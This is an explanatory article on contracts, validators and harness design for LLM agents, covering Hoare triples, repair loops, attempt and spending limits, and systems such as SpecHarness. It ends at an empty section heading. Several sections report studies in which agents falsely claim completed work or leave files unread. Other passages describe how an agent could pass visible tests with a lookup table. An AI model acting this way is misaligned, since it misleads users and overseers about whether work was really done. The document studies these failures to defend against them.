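# Contracts, validators and acceptance tests for LLM agents, and what they guarantee

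## What a contract for an LLM agent is

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and generates text. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program, called the harness, runs it in a loop and gives it tools to read and edit files, run code or send requests to other systems. The harness executes the tool calls that the model writes, returns the results to the model and determines the next step, including when the job is over. A contract for an agent records the inputs the agent may use, the operations it may perform and the conditions its output must meet before the harness accepts it. Programs called validators check those conditions, and each returns pass or fail with its evidence.

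Such a record is needed because most harnesses end a job without checking the work. In the agent frameworks that *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes as dominant, the agent reports that it has finished, and the harness marks the step complete and moves to the next one. Some workflow platforms do put the completion condition in code, but usually in the same codebase as the work, where only discipline keeps the two separate.

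An agent's report that it completed a task can be false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service tasks by eight families of models. The benchmark measures success by comparing the final state of the database with the state the task called for, regardless of what the agent writes. In one typical failure, an airline agent announced a $686 refund that the database did not record. Among the 1,730 failed runs, the share that ended with a false claim of success was 45% in the airline domain, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. In telecom the simulated customer could check the state independently, but Advani does not claim that this is the proven cause of the lower rate.

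Most of the runs succeeded, so most claims of success were true. If every successful run ended with such a claim, about 7% of the claims were false. Advani had other language models judge from the transcripts which claims were false. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, no set-up scored above 0.65. The judges relied on the same confident closing sentences that would have misled the customer.

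Newer models still overstate what they have done. In *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, claimed completion 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than their work passed the official tests. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents doing review tasks left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent's report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

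### Preconditions and postconditions

Contracts for programs are much older than language models. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced a notation for what a piece of code achieves, now known as a Hoare triple. It is now usually written {P} C {Q}, which means that if the precondition P is true before the command C starts, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q is true afterwards. (Hoare wrote it as P{Q}R, where Q is the program.)

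A square-root function makes a good small case, and the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's used one to explain the idea. The function may require that its input x is not negative. In return it may guarantee that the square of its answer r differs from x by no more than 0.0001:

{x ≥ 0}  r := sqrt(x)  {|x − r²| ≤ 0.0001}

For x = 2, an answer of 1.41421 meets the postcondition, but 1.41 does not. For x = −1, the contract requires nothing of the function. The postcondition constrains only the square of the answer, so −3 counts as a root of 9. If a caller needs the positive root, the postcondition must also require r ≥ 0.

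The words "and C finishes" limit the triple to runs that end. Hoare's example divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction. If the divisor is zero, the program subtracts zero forever and the triple is still true. For the same reason, an agent that never stops cannot violate any postcondition. This is one reason to set a limit on attempts or spending alongside the contract, as Bhardwaj and colleagues do.

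Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, used the triple to divide responsibility in large programs between the caller of a routine, which is the client, and the routine itself, which is the supplier. In one example, a client in Paris sends a parcel by courier. The client must keep the parcel to 5 kg and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but can ignore parcels that are too heavy or unpaid. In Meyer's language, Eiffel, the programmer writes the precondition in the routine after the word "require" and the postcondition after "ensure". A precondition that fails during a run indicates a bug in the caller, and a postcondition that fails indicates a bug in the routine.

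The square-root function therefore should not test for negative input, which is the caller's job. Meyer held that a condition belongs in either the precondition or the body of the routine, never both, because redundant checks add complexity, which leads to bugs. A program can check its own conditions while it runs, but Meyer saw this mainly as a debugging aid. To him, a violation always meant a mistake in the code.

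### When the command is a model call

When the command C is a call to a language model, the triple keeps its form, but it can no longer be proved the way Hoare intended. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes such a command as C = M(π(x)), meaning that the program inserts its current state x into a prompt template π and sends the result to the model M. Hoare assumed that anyone can in principle deduce what a program does from its text, but nobody can deduce from a model's weights that its next reply will name a valid file. Replies also vary from run to run, and anything the model reads can influence them, including an instruction that a stranger has planted in a web page.

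Weng and colleagues argue that for such a call, Q "never holds by construction" and holds only where the program checks it. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because an unchecked reply may happen to satisfy Q, but the rest of the program cannot rely on that.

Two of Meyer's practices therefore have to change. First, a failed postcondition is now an ordinary event, so the checks stay on in production and the harness needs a way to handle failures. Usually it reports the failed check to the agent, which revises the work and resubmits it. Engineers call this a repair loop. Second, the redundant checking that Meyer disliked is needed, but only at the boundary between harness and agent, because the harness has no grounds for trusting the agent. His rule about blame still applies. If the harness supplied the wrong file, the harness is at fault, and the agent cannot fix the problem by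 revising its work.

Suppose that the job is to write the square-root function itself, in a file called roots.py that belongs to an existing project. The contract has three parts:

- The inputs are the task description and the project at one fixed version.
- The permitted operations are reading any file in the project, editing roots.py and running the project's tests. The agent may not use the network or edit the tests.
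- The acceptance tests require that roots.py loads, that the project's existing tests still pass, and that for 1,000 chosen values of x between 0 and a million the function returns an r ≥ 0 with |x − r²| ≤ 0.0001.

The inputs correspond to P, and the acceptance tests correspond to Q, or to as much of Q as a program can check. The permitted operations have no counterpart in the square-root triple, because a conventional routine performs the steps in its text, where its author can see them. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, and if it deletes a database along the way, its work is unacceptable even if roots.py is correct.

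Even a contract this small is easy to get wrong. It has an upper limit of a million because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10¹⁰ are about two millionths apart, so for many x near 10²⁰, no number the format can store has a square within 0.0001 of x. If the tests had used values in that range, no honest solution could have passed. A sensible contract therefore includes an escalation, a permitted way for the agent to stop and report that it cannot meet the terms.

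### How strongly a constraint binds

Writing a condition down does not make it hold. Weng and colleagues rank constraints by what it would take to break them.

The weakest constraints are those that the program states in the prompt but never verifies. TradingAgents, an open-source system for financial analysis, asks its market analyst for at most eight indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. A model error or a planted instruction can therefore break the limit. In the 40 open-source systems that the survey covered, 67% of the constraints in requests to the model were never verified.

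A constraint checked in code is sturdier. UFO, an agent that operates a computer, validates each reply against a schema, which fixes the fields a reply must have and the type of value in each. Only a bug in the check lets a malformed reply through. (A well-formed reply with the wrong contents is another matter, since the schema does not cover it.)

The best constraint is one that the agent has no means of breaking. If the harness never exposes a tool to the model, the model cannot use that tool, whatever it reads and however badly it errs. The agent must also have no other way to do the same thing, so removing the tool that deletes files achieves little if the agent still has a command line.

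The roots.py contract's rule against editing the tests could be implemented at any of these levels. The harness could include the rule in the prompt. It could compare the test files with the originals after the run and reject the work if they differ. Or it could keep the tests on a machine the agent cannot reach, and run them there.

### Wrong verdicts

Validators are programs, so they can have mistakes. A false acceptance occurs when a validator passes a wrong output. For example, if the agent can see the 1,000 test values, it can write a roots.py that looks up the answer to each and returns 0 for everything else. The function would pass every acceptance test but be useless. Held-out tests are meant to catch this, because the agent never sees them or gets feedback from them.

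A false rejection is the opposite error, where a validator rejects a correct output. For example, a test that requires the answer for x = 2 to match a stored 1.4142135623730951 digit for digit would fail a function that returned 1.41421, even though that answer is well within the agreed tolerance.

A false rejection is noticeable during a run because the agent gets its work back, uses up attempts and may spoil a good answer while trying to fix it. A false acceptance ends the job and looks exactly like success, so, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, nothing signals an error. They prove that their own harness never marks a step as done without a verdict from an independent check, but they add that this establishes only that a verdict exists. Whether the verdict is correct depends on the check.

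### Testing and proof

Even if the validators make no mistakes and the agent cannot see the test values, a thousand passes leave most of the function's behaviour unexamined, because the 64-bit floating-point format has more than four billion billion numbers between 0 and a million.

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered the same difficulty for a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. Testing only a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

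*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to the remark. If a function has few enough possible inputs to test every one, doing so proves the function correct. A validator for a routine that converts the twelve months to their numbers can therefore be complete, but hardly any job worth giving to an agent has so few possible inputs.

A proof covers every case described by the specification, the full statement of what the output must do. To prove roots.py correct, someone would show from its code that for every x in the permitted range, the function ends and the postcondition holds. This reasoning can be applied to roots.py because it is an ordinary program, even though a model wrote it, but it can't be applied in the same way to the agent. Formal contract languages build on this reasoning. Hoare noted that a proof holds only if the compiler and hardware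 behave as it assumes, and that his axioms could not prove that a program ends, which takes a separate argument.

### Three claims about finished work

When someone reports that an agent's work "passed", they may mean that the output satisfied the checks. In that case, the validators ran on this version of roots.py and returned pass, and anyone with the files can run them again to confirm the result.

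A stronger claim is that the output satisfies the specification, here for every x from 0 to a million. Passing the tests supports this claim, but how strongly depends on which values the tests used and whether the agent could see them. The lookup table passed all the checks but violates the specification for almost every input.

Another claim is that the output is what the user needed, which can be false even when the function meets its specification. If x is 0.0001, the true square root is 0.01, but a function that returns 0 meets the specification because 0² differs from x by exactly the permitted 0.0001. A user who works with quantities of that size would get zeros instead of usable roots. Neither a perfect test suite nor a proof would reveal the problem, since both check the function against a tolerance that was wrong for her purpose. Hoare wrote that the most important property of a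 program is "whether it accomplishes the intentions of its ...", and he offered proof as a way to establish this only if someone can describe those intentions rigorously.

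## How a contracted run works, step by step

Suppose a shop owner wants a program that totals her sales by week. The input is one read-only file with three rows: 100 on Sunday 1 March 2026, 40 on Monday 2 March, and a refund of 10 on Wednesday 4 March, recorded as −10. The agent may read that file, write one program and run the visible tests. The harness accepts the program if its output has the columns week_start and total, no week appears twice, and the totals sum to 130.

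The agent's first program skips rows with negative amounts, so it drops the refund and prints a single week with a total of 140. The columns are right and no week repeats, but the sum is wrong, so the harness rejects the program and returns the failed check: expected 130, got 140. The agent removes the filter and resubmits. The total is now 130, all three tests pass, and the harness accepts the program.

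The accepted program starts its weeks on Sunday, so all three rows fall in the week of 1 March. The owner wanted weeks to start on Monday, which would put Sunday's 100 in the week of 23 February and the other two rows, which total 30, in the week of 2 March.

| Version | Weekly totals | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 1 March: 140 | 140 | Fails the sum test |
| Attempt 2 | 1 March: 130 | 130 | Passes every test |
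| What the owner wanted | 23 February: 100; 2 March: 30 | 130 | Passes every test |

Moving a sale from one week to another leaves the sum unchanged, so no test distinguishes attempt 2 from the version the owner wanted. A program that ignored the file and printed "1 March, 130" would also pass. If her task description mentioned Monday, attempt 2 violates its specification and the tests missed the violation. If it didn't, attempt 2 may meet its specification and still give her the wrong figures.

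### Cheap checks first

A harness can save time by running its fastest validators first and stopping at the first failure. *PYTHALAB-MERA* (Iscan, 2026) describes a controller for small coding models that works this way. It checks the program's syntax, then looks for undefined names, then checks that the program has the interface the task prescribes. After that it tries the program's imports, runs the program and, where the task allows, tests its behaviour. The three sales tests are all behaviour tests, so a program with a missing bracket would fail the syntax check and never reach them.

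This order also keeps the feedback short, because a syntax error would otherwise make every later check fail. But each attempt reveals only one fault, so a program with a bad import and a wrong total needs at least two repairs. Iscan's controller allows three attempts in all.

Some requirements are hard to turn into a deterministic test, so a harness can ask another language model to judge whether the work meets them. Iscan's controller lets such a judge veto a program but never approve one. A program is acceptable if the validators passed and the judge did not veto it, which the judge may do only when it is highly confident that the program is wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues impose the same restriction and prove that such a judge can only shrink the set of accepted outputs. It therefore cannot add false acceptances, though it can add false rejections. An agent that persuades the judge not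 to veto its work still cannot get that work accepted unless the other validators pass.

Iscan defines an accepted program as one that passed this pipeline, which does not guarantee that the program is correct. On three hard programming tasks, each run three times, the controller got 8 of 9 programs through validation, while a plain self-repair loop got none through. Both used the same model, validators and attempt limit, so the result does not show whether ordering the checks helps. The controller also selected earlier attempts and code to put in the prompt, and Iscan did not test the controller's parts separately. On a broader set of 11 tasks, run once each, the controller got 11 programs through and the self-repair loop got 10.

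### Whose failure it is

When a check fails, either the work is wrong or the validator is broken, and the failure can look the same in both cases. For example, a validator might be unable to parse a file. If the agent's program wrote the file, the agent should get the error message and another attempt. If the file contains the validator's own reference data, no edit the agent is permitted to make can fix it, and the run should stop.

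Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore give validators a third verdict, incapacity, alongside pass and reject. The contract's author lists in advance the files that the agent may not write. A validator may report incapacity only if there is a problem with one of those files or if the call to the validator is malformed. If the agent's output is empty or garbled, the validator must reject it. Before they adopted this rule, 24 validators in their catalogue reported incapacity for such outputs, which ended the run even though the validator already had the message that the agent needed.

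### Evidence, replies and checkpoints

Each attempt in a repair loop can change the code, and a test result describes only the version that was tested. Suppose the harness ran another round after attempt 2 and mistakenly sent the agent the old message, "expected 130, got 140". The agent might then subtract 10 from a total that was already right. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, found that outdated reports like this can lead models to restore bugs they had already fixed.

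Their remedy is to attach every result to the exact code and tests that produced it. The harness computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the contents change. It then stores the evidence as a record with four parts:

E = (hash of the code, hash of the test suite, run identifier, result)

The harness may use this evidence to request a revision only if the code hash matches the current program and the suite hash matches the current test suite. If the owner adds a test for Monday weeks, the earlier pass on the old suite no longer counts. Gao and colleagues' reference implementation, StateSeal, also ties the evidence to the surrounding files and the validator, since in a job like this one the same program gives a different total when someone adds a row to the input. The evidence can still be wrong when the hashes match, because a faulty test gives faulty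 results.

The agent's replies need a fixed form as well. In free text, a reply that contains no usable code might mean that the program needs no change, or it might be a failed attempt to send one. Gao and colleagues allow three replies:

- **Keep** leaves the program as it is.
- **Patch** supplies new code.
- **Escalate** gives a reason why the agent cannot proceed.

Only a patch that the harness can parse may change the program. In some recorded runs, a correct program was lost because the model replied only that it was done, and the parser treated the reply as an invalid patch. Escalation also lets the agent point out that nobody has said which day starts the week, but nothing in the protocol ensures that the agent notices the question.

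Finally, the harness keeps a checkpoint of the last version that passed the required checks and returns to it when a later change fails. Iscan's controller instead writes each new program over the old one before validating it. Validation determines only whether the program is accepted, so a failed candidate stays in place until the next one replaces it.

### The five-step transaction

Gao and colleagues combine these mechanisms into a transaction that the harness repeats. They designed it for repairing existing code, so this walkthrough starts at the point in the sales run where attempt 1 is the current program and no version has passed yet.

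1. The harness runs a named test suite on the current program and records the result with both hashes. Attempt 1 gives 140.
2. It compares the hashes with the program and suite it meant to test. If either differs, it rejects the evidence or runs the tests again.
3. It asks the agent for one typed reply. The agent sends attempt 2 as a patch, which becomes a candidate.
4. It tests the candidate before adopting it. If the candidate fails, the harness keeps the current program or returns to the checkpoint, and it never overwrites the checkpoint with a failed version. Attempt 2 passes and becomes both the current program and the checkpoint.
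5. It stops if its completion policy accepts the adopted program. Otherwise it goes back to step 1, as long as some budget remains.

Whatever the model does, these steps prevent the harness from adopting a patch based on evidence whose hash does not match the current state, and they prevent a garbled reply from erasing the checkpoint. Both guarantees depend on the harness and the machine it runs on working as designed. Neither ensures that a patch is correct, as Gao and colleagues point out. The program with Sunday weeks, for example, went through all five steps with matching hashes and an intact checkpoint.

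If the steps are followed strictly, it is also hard for the agent to learn from a rejected patch. After a rejection, the current program is the old one again. The report on the patch no longer matches it, so the agent must start from the old program and the old evidence. A harness could avoid this by running a lenient check at step 4 and the full tests at step 5, but the checkpoint would then be only as reliable as the lenient check.

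StateSeal also reruns the checks on the exact version it is about to deliver. If attempt 2 had relied on a temporary file left by attempt 1, a rerun in a clean copy of the project would expose the problem. A rerun can also catch a test that passes only some of the time, although such a test may pass twice in a row. The rerun uses the same checks, so the test for Monday is still missing.

### Limits on attempts

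The steps so far don't guarantee that the run ends, because an agent could send wrong patches forever. The simplest remedy is to set a maximum number of attempts, m. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a loop with this limit stops after at most m attempts, provided that every agent call and every validator run ends. The proof needs little more than a counter that rises by one on each pass.

They add a softer limit that stops the loop after w attempts in a row without progress. If the last progress came at attempt j, the run ends after at most

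min(m, w + j)

attempts. They tested this with m = 10, w = 3 and a scripted worker that stalled on purpose. When the worker made progress on 0, 1, 2 or 4 attempts before stalling, the loop stopped after 3, 4, 5 and 7 attempts, exactly as predicted. With a script in place of an agent, the test confirms the controller's arithmetic and little else. The hard limit is still necessary, because an agent that alternated between totals of 140 and 90 would look as if it were making progress.

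Jobs with several steps are harder to bound. Suppose a second agent draws a chart from the weekly totals, and a failed chart can send the work back to the totals step. The repair is useless unless the totals step gets its attempts back, but restoring attempts undoes the counter on which the simple proof relies. If each step also had its own allowance of repairs, two steps could send work back to each other forever, each with credit left. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore require one repair limit, R, for the whole job, which nothing may reset. If step v may make m_v attempts in each round, then

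total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ m_v

With three attempts for the totals, two for the chart and one repair, the maximum is 2 × (3 + 2) = 10. The owner can work this out from the contract before the job starts. The theorem again assumes that every call ends, and it excludes jobs waiting for a person's approval.

A guarantee that a loop will stop does not mean it will succeed. One of their own loops used up its attempts and stopped on every run, as the theorem guarantees, because the agent process was returning empty output and nothing recorded this.

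The proof that no step counts as done without a validator's verdict follows from the same procedure. Only one line can return "done", and that line reads the verdict, while no branch reads the agent's account of its work. The verdict is independent only if the agent also cannot write to the validator's files. The harness saves each verdict in a log where every entry includes the hash of the previous one, so an outsider can later check that the verdicts exist and that nobody has altered an earlier entry. Somebody must keep a copy of the final hash elsewhere, because no later entry contains the last entry's hash, and anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash.

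A limit works only if it covers the loop that repeats. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 repositories of agent code and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects. Their tool finds only loops visible in the source code, so the count is a minimum. Common frameworks offer caps on turns or iterations, but developers omit them, disable them or put them in the wrong place. In one project, a function that looks from outside like a single model call loops for as long as the model keeps requesting web searches. A cap on the agent's turns could count all the model calls in that loop as one turn.

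### Limits on time

The termination proofs assume that every call ends, which a time limit can ensure. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' design, the contract gives the agent a total time W and reserves the last part, r, for winding down. The agent must finish its attempts by W − r. It can then use the remaining time to record what it has established, so that a later run doesn't have to start from nothing.

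The harness does not interrupt a validator, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. A run with a declared limit of W can therefore last up to W + G, where G is the validator's own time limit. By default, the software sets G equal to W, so a job with a declared limit of one hour could take two hours.

They also found that their harness checked the time limit only between attempts, although all 69 loops in their catalogue declared one. One loop with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default stopped it. Fixing this revealed that in 65 of the loops, the contract allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, while real agents took a median of 48 seconds for one. Nobody had noticed that the limit was too short, because the scripted worker in the tests finished each attempt in under half a second.

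### Limits on spending

A run can stay within its attempt limit and still cost too much. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a word or less, and one attempt may involve many model calls. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

Their contract has seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource budgets, a time limit, success criteria and termination conditions. Each run ends as fulfilled, violated (a budget ran out), expired (the time ran out) or terminated (someone cancelled it). Each success criterion has a weight, and the contract is fulfilled when the weights of the criteria that are met add up to a threshold. The threshold needs to be set with care, because a low one lets a run fulfil the contract while failing some criteria. For example,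 if the three sales tests had equal weights and the threshold were two thirds, attempt 1 would fulfil the contract with a total of 140.

Ye and Tan measured the effect of limits on 70 programming problems, where one agent wrote code and another ran the tests and reviewed it. The pair had 50,000 tokens and three rounds under contract, compared with six rounds and no token limit without one. The contract cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The agents solved 37 problems under contract and 42 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). With only 70 problems, though, the significance test could easily have missed a real loss of that size.

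It is also unclear which limit produced the saving. The contracted agents had fewer rounds, a token cap and prompts that included their remaining budget. Their average use was far below the cap, so the cap can rarely have stopped them. Without a contract, the standard deviation of token use was about 73,000, more than twice the average, which suggests that a few runs used a large share of the tokens. That fits Ye and Tan's view that contracts are mainly useful for preventing runaway jobs.

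They acknowledge that the harness can't stop the call that breaks the budget, because it receives a call's token count only when the call returns. It can only block the next call. In another of their experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the harness stopped it.

The alternative is to reserve the money before each call. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime in which the harness sets aside the maximum the call could use, then charges the actual amount afterwards. If it can't determine that amount, it charges the maximum. This controls only the accounting, and a bookkeeping failure cannot undo anything the agent has already done to an outside system.

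*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets and presents a library that estimates the cost of each call and refuses any call that would exceed the cap. The library never overspent in 382 live sessions. For a single agent, a four-line counter using the same estimates did just as well, and Ye and Tan's system performed about equally in a direct comparison. The library has an advantage when several agents share a budget, because two of them can check the balance at the same moment, both see enough money and both spend it. An unprotected counter overspent this way in all 30 trials, but adding proper locking prevented it in every trial. Khan's library makes the compiler reject the unprotected version, so the programmer doesn't have to remember the lock.

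The cautious default estimate reserves four to six times what calls actually use, so near the end of a budget the harness will refuse calls that would have fitted.

Letting the agent watch its own budget is not a good substitute. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to predict, as they worked, how much more budget they would need. The agents' ability at the tasks correlated only loosely with their ability to predict (about 0.35).

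Even a cap that the harness enforces in advance is weaker for reasoning models. Providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens, which the usual limit on output length does not restrict, so the harness has no reliable maximum to reserve. Khan recommends using the provider's controls on reasoning as the main limit for these models, with the harness's cap as a backup.

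## The case for letting an outside program decide

In the sales run, the harness accepted the second program because three tests passed, regardless of what the agent wrote about its work. A harness could instead leave the decision to the agent, which has information about what it changed and why, and can write checks for requirements that have no test. Given these advantages, the rule that only a separate program may record a requirement as met needs justification.

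The argument for an outside program is that an agent's errors and its judgement of its own work come from the same source, so an agent that has misread the task will check its work against the misreading. An outside program can also be wrong, but people can inspect and test it before the run, and a deterministic one gives the same verdict on the same work however confident the agent sounds.

### What an agent's own check is worth

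Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, ran ten agents on 89 command-line tasks. In each run, they found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the machine's state at that point, and ran the official tests on it. They then compared the result with that of the agent's own checks.

The agents checked their work in 99.5% of these runs, although their basic instructions didn't ask them to. If a check exposed an error, the solution really was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and a solution that passed its agent's own check was right only 51.5% of the time. Since 31.9% of first solutions were right to begin with, a pass is some evidence of correctness, but not enough to accept the work on. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reliable passes, and even those were right only 67.3% of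 the time. (Language models labelled where each solution was complete and what the checks showed. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the labels were fully correct 77% to 87% of the time, depending on the model.)

Self-checking still helps a lot. The share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points, to 57.3%, between the first complete solution and the end of the run. The agent should therefore keep looking for its own errors, but the job should not end just because it finds none.

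### Separating the proposal from the decision

Li and colleagues, who measured overclaiming in seven models, give the fullest version of this view. Under their "State Authority Principle", the agent may interpret the task, plan, use tools, repair its work and ask to finish. Only an outside runtime may record that a requirement has been met, and only on evidence from a trusted validator.

In one customer-service task in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a user gives the agent false information to obtain a cancellation that the company's policy forbids. A gate written in ordinary code looks up the customer's eligibility in the database before it allows any cancellation, so it doesn't rely on the user's account, which can mislead the model. With the gate, the agents handled the task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, compared with at most 1 of 16 without it. The gate can block a forbidden action,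 but the agent still has to find a permitted one. On another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five runs because it kept retrying and never found a permitted plan.

Besides being a separate program, the decider must not rely on the agent's own account of its work. In *StateAct* (2026), when the agent asks to finish, a new verifier starts that sees the task instruction and the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons. It must find the finished work itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate applications through the screen, also requires evidence that the agent made the change, so that it can't get credit for a setting that was already right. Its verifier also confirms that protected fields still show their old values.

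The record of decisions needs the same protection. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep theirs outside the folder where the agent works. To test their design, they pair a worker that always claims to be finished with a validator that always refuses, and the run must halt without counting as done. *RegenHarness* (2026), a harness for robots, divides the decision between a verifier and a commit gate. The verifier determines whether the evidence meets a step's conditions, and the gate then determines whether that verdict may change the current version of the task. Once every step is recorded, another verifier rechecks the original goal before the harness reports success to the user.

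*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) proposed this separation for agents before Li and colleagues did. In its system, agents claim that work is complete, and a verifier that cannot alter the work accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier accepts a claim only if eleven conditions hold, including adequate evidence, a clear owner and no unresolved blocker, and it rejects anything unclear. Of 1,800 recorded verifications with a known outcome, 1,791 ended in success, but Nguyen and Tran warn that this 99.5% is not a task success rate. Almost 98% of the events came from one reporting cluster, only 17 came from production, and the study did not compare the system with one that lacked the gate. The study therefore documents a design that people can audit, but offers no evidence that the design improves the work.

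They also ran a second checker alongside the first, without letting it block anything. It would have blocked 518 claims, and only 2 of those blocks would have been correct, so they kept it as an adviser with no power to block. An outside program can be far worse at judging claims than the agent, so the case for letting one decide needs a way to determine which validators should be given authority.

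### From a task description to enforced requirements

SpecHarness, the system that Li and colleagues built, starts with the text that the agent will see: the task, any guidelines, reusable instructions known as skills, and the files in the workspace. Before the agent starts, a language model called the compiler splits this text into units and extracts the requirements, each with a link to its source. SpecHarness then sorts them:

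- **Enforced** requirements can block an action or prevent the agent from finishing.
- **Advisory** requirements reach the agent as guidance but cannot block anything.
- **Abstained** requirements are those that SpecHarness declines to judge.

The agent keeps any leftover text as context. The harness enforces a requirement only if it is mandatory, its details come from the source text, the harness has a trusted way to observe the result, and the requirement's validator has passed qualification. In the sales job, the column names would meet these conditions. So would a rule that weeks start on Monday, if the owner had asked for it, but if she never mentioned Monday, there would be no such rule to extract. A request to "keep the code readable" would be advisory.

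Li and colleagues chose the compiler by testing seven models on 14 separate tasks, in which they had marked 81 requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol found the most, 77. They then froze the compiler and applied it to the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to produce files and other artifacts, and it extracted 509 requirements. They later compared these with the 585 official test functions. Of those functions, 573 dealt with the same broad aspect of the work as an extracted requirement, but only 406 also matched in detail, such as a specific path or field.

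The outside program thus enforces a language model's interpretation of the task. One advantage is that the agent cannot influence that interpretation during the run. However, if the compiler has misread the task, SpecHarness will enforce the mistake.

### When a validator may block

A validator may block work only if it can observe everything it needs within the part of the system that the harness treats as trusted. Its criterion must be deterministic and tied to a source, and it must return the same result for the same workspace. It must also give the expected result on every prepared test case: work that satisfies the requirement, work that violates it in a specific way, missing or malformed files, and failures of the tools it relies on.

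Of 278 candidate validators for SkillsBench, 250 qualified. They gave the expected result in 1,929 of 1,946 prepared cases. Testing validators this way is useful for filtering out broken ones, but a validator that misreads the task will still pass every case if the cases rest on the same misreading.

A qualified validator returns passed, failed or error. An error leaves the official record unchanged, and the agent cannot finish while the affected requirement remains mandatory. A crashed validator therefore can't cause a false acceptance, though it can delay correct work.

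### Closing every route to the same effect

Some requirements limit what the agent does along the way, such as where it may write files. Because the agent may have several ways to do the same thing, SpecHarness calls an action a closed only if

for every available route π that has the same effect as a, the harness either governs π as it governs a, or denies π.

If an action is closed in this sense, the agent cannot perform it without approval. Li and colleagues tested the condition with 1,628 cases and found 11 violations. Four involved subprocesses (programs started by other programs), three involved file path handling, and the rest used alternative or fallback routes. The researchers withdrew the guarantee wherever a bypass remained.

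Of the 250 enforced requirements, 110 concerned closed actions, so SpecHarness could block a violation before it happened. For the other 140, it let the agent act in an isolated workspace and checked the effect afterwards. This later check is enough to keep a bad file from being accepted, but it would not protect against an action with permanent consequences outside the workspace.

The condition applies to every available route, but an audit can check only the routes on its map. Li and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only if the map is complete, and it excludes undeclared outside channels and compromised components.

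### When results expire and the agent may finish

One SkillsBench task requires a web page with a chart. The page must be saved at a fixed location and work offline, using a local copy of the charting library. When the agent requests to write the files, SpecHarness checks that they belong in the permitted folder before allowing the write. It then inspects the files itself instead of relying on the tool's message that the write succeeded. If the validator passes them, SpecHarness records the result in a ledger that the agent cannot edit, along with the versions of the files that the result depends on.

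Like a test result tied to a hash of the code, the pass expires if the agent then edits the page. Here, any requirement whose result depended on the expired one also loses its pass. If SpecHarness cannot determine whether an input has changed, it treats the result as unknown and runs the validator again.

Li and colleagues made 248 deliberate changes to files, settings and other dependencies, which affected 595 recorded results. All 595 expired, and 570 were restored after new checks. Of the 228 tasks involved, 218 recovered after repair. With expiry switched off, outdated results necessarily stayed usable after every change. The experiment shows that the expiry mechanism works for dependencies someone has declared, but the mechanism could not detect a change in a database that nobody had listed.

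The rule for finishing follows from the ledger:

finish allowed ⇒ for every active mandatory requirement, the ledger holds a result that satisfies it and is still current

A single failed, missing or expired result keeps the job open. Requirements that SpecHarness left as advisory play no part in the rule.

### The SkillsBench results

Li and colleagues ran seven models on the 87 tasks, with and without SpecHarness. The official tests stayed hidden during the runs and supplied no feedback. On average, the share of runs that passed the official tests rose from 61.1% to 73.1%, and the share that the system accepted although the work was wrong fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. The improvement in pass rate was statistically significant for every model.

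GPT-5.6 Sol did best. Its pass rate rose from 71.3% to 85.1%, and its rate of accepted but wrong runs fell from 28.7% to 6.9%. But that 6.9% is a share of all runs, including those SpecHarness refused. Someone who receives accepted work needs to know the share of accepted runs that were wrong.

In whole runs, 74 of the 87 passed the official tests and 6 were accepted but wrong. SpecHarness therefore accepted at most 80 runs, so the share of accepted runs that were wrong was at least

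6 / (74 + 6) = 7.5%

The share of accepted runs that were wrong would be higher if SpecHarness refused some of the 74 correct runs, but Li and colleagues do not report how many it refused. For all seven models, the same calculation gives at least 12.8 / (73.1 + 12.8) = 14.9%, or about one accepted run in seven.

Runs with SpecHarness used 53% more tokens and took 24% longer than runs without it. These figures exclude the work of extracting the requirements and preparing the validators.

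### How much the outside decision contributed

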